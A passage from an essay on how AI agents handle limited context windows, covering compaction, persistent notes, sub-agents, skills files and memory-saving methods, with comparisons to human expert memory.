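This is the best direct evidence for that half of the argument, but the model could still have combined the examples into a rule when it read the new question. Copying from similar examples is also a sensible way to sort customers' questions, since no short rule covers all 77 types. A better test would use labels that follow a rule unrelated to how similar the examples look, such as whether an order number is divisible by 7. The main models in the study had about 7 billion weights and answered immediately, whereas current models can write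 down a possible rule and check it against the examples before answering.

Even a model that only copies the answer from the most similar example is using a general method of a kind, because this works for any set of labelled examples. In Logan's theory, practised people also answer from memories of earlier cases, although they need long-term memory for what a model can keep in its context window.

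### A task of three million tokens

Agents can fill a window of any size, because every file they open and every test they run adds text. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input. Suppose it is looking for a bug in a large program, and each step adds 8,000 tokens of code, test results and reasoning. The window is full after 115 steps, and a task of 400 steps produces 3.2 million tokens.

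The standard solution is compaction, which replaces the full text with the model's own summary. If a summary takes 10,000 tokens, there is room for another 114 steps before the next summary, so a 400-step task needs three. If each summary keeps 80% of the details in the text before it, about half (0.8³) of the details from the beginning are left after the third. OpenAI warns that compaction can leave out why an attempted fix failed, in which case the agent may waste time trying it again.

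In September 2026, OpenAI added another method to Codex, its programming tool. With it, Astra can keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search the full text of earlier windows for anything the notes leave out. If the agent writes 100 tokens of notes per step, the notes take up 40,000 tokens after 400 steps, about 4% of the window. The other 3.2 million tokens stay in storage, where the agent can search them.

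An agent can also delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, which is another run of a model that has its own context window and reports back. If 20 sub-agents each read 150,000 tokens and return a 2,000-token report, they read 3 million tokens in total, but the main agent receives only 40,000. Each part of the task has to be small enough for one window, just as people choose groups of Minesweeper squares small enough to hold in mind.

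Many agents also have skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work, such as preparing a company's monthly accounts. The software shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model opens the full instructions only when it needs them. With 50 skills, descriptions of 100 tokens each take up 5,000 tokens, while full instructions of 5,000 tokens each would take up 250,000. Similarly, according to the theory of long-term working memory, experts keep a few cues in mind and retrieve the details from long-term memory.

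Carrying work forward can help a model a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for the test. With the same weights, it scored 99.9% at a lower cost when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long sessions. The working state therefore made the difference, though either of these two changes could have mattered more. Keeping more working state clearly helped Astra play unfamiliar games, which should be difficult for a system that relies only on stored responses to familiar situations. The scores do not show how Astra solved them.

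### Pressure to compress, and who responds to it

These methods partly support the argument about limits. When a window fills up, an agent must decide what to keep, and dividing a task among sub-agents resembles people's use of subgoals. But compaction shortens a description of the task so far without replacing many specialised rules with one general procedure. Skills reduce the need for general procedures, since they let an agent draw on more special cases without filling its window. Searchable old windows also reduce the need to compress, because an agent can still find facts that its notes leave out.

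Engineers designed most of this. They decided when the software should summarise, where it should store notes and how the model should choose a skill, and people often write the skills. Behaviour designed this way is weak evidence about what a model would develop under pressure. The agent that Zhou and colleagues trained is better evidence, because it learned what to keep in its summaries while being rewarded only for correct answers. Delegation may also be partly learned. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 is better than earlier models at delegating to sub-agents without being told to.

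Some skills seem to compensate for a model's weaknesses rather than for limited context. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes launch advice that prompts and skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive for Fable", and that users should consider removing them if the model does better without them. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a million-token window, the same as Fable 5, so a larger window cannot explain why the newer model needs fewer instructions.

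Cost is another reason to compress, even when the context window isn't full. An agent normally sends its whole context to the model again at every step. In the example above, the first 115 steps produce 920,000 tokens of text, but the model receives a total of about 53 million input tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* shows a similar imbalance, with 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens over a set of tests, or about 100 input tokens for each output token. Providers reduce the cost by storing the activations for text they have already processed.

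Developers also compress these stored activations to save memory. According to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a model reading a million tokens in 2022 would have needed more than 130 terabytes of memory in addition to its weights, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 megabytes. Developers achieved part of the saving by no longer storing a huge table of intermediate results, and part by representing each token with fewer bits. Having only 890 bytes per token to store what the model will need later could favour more compact representations of the text, but it doesn't particularly favour searching for a plan over using a heuristic.
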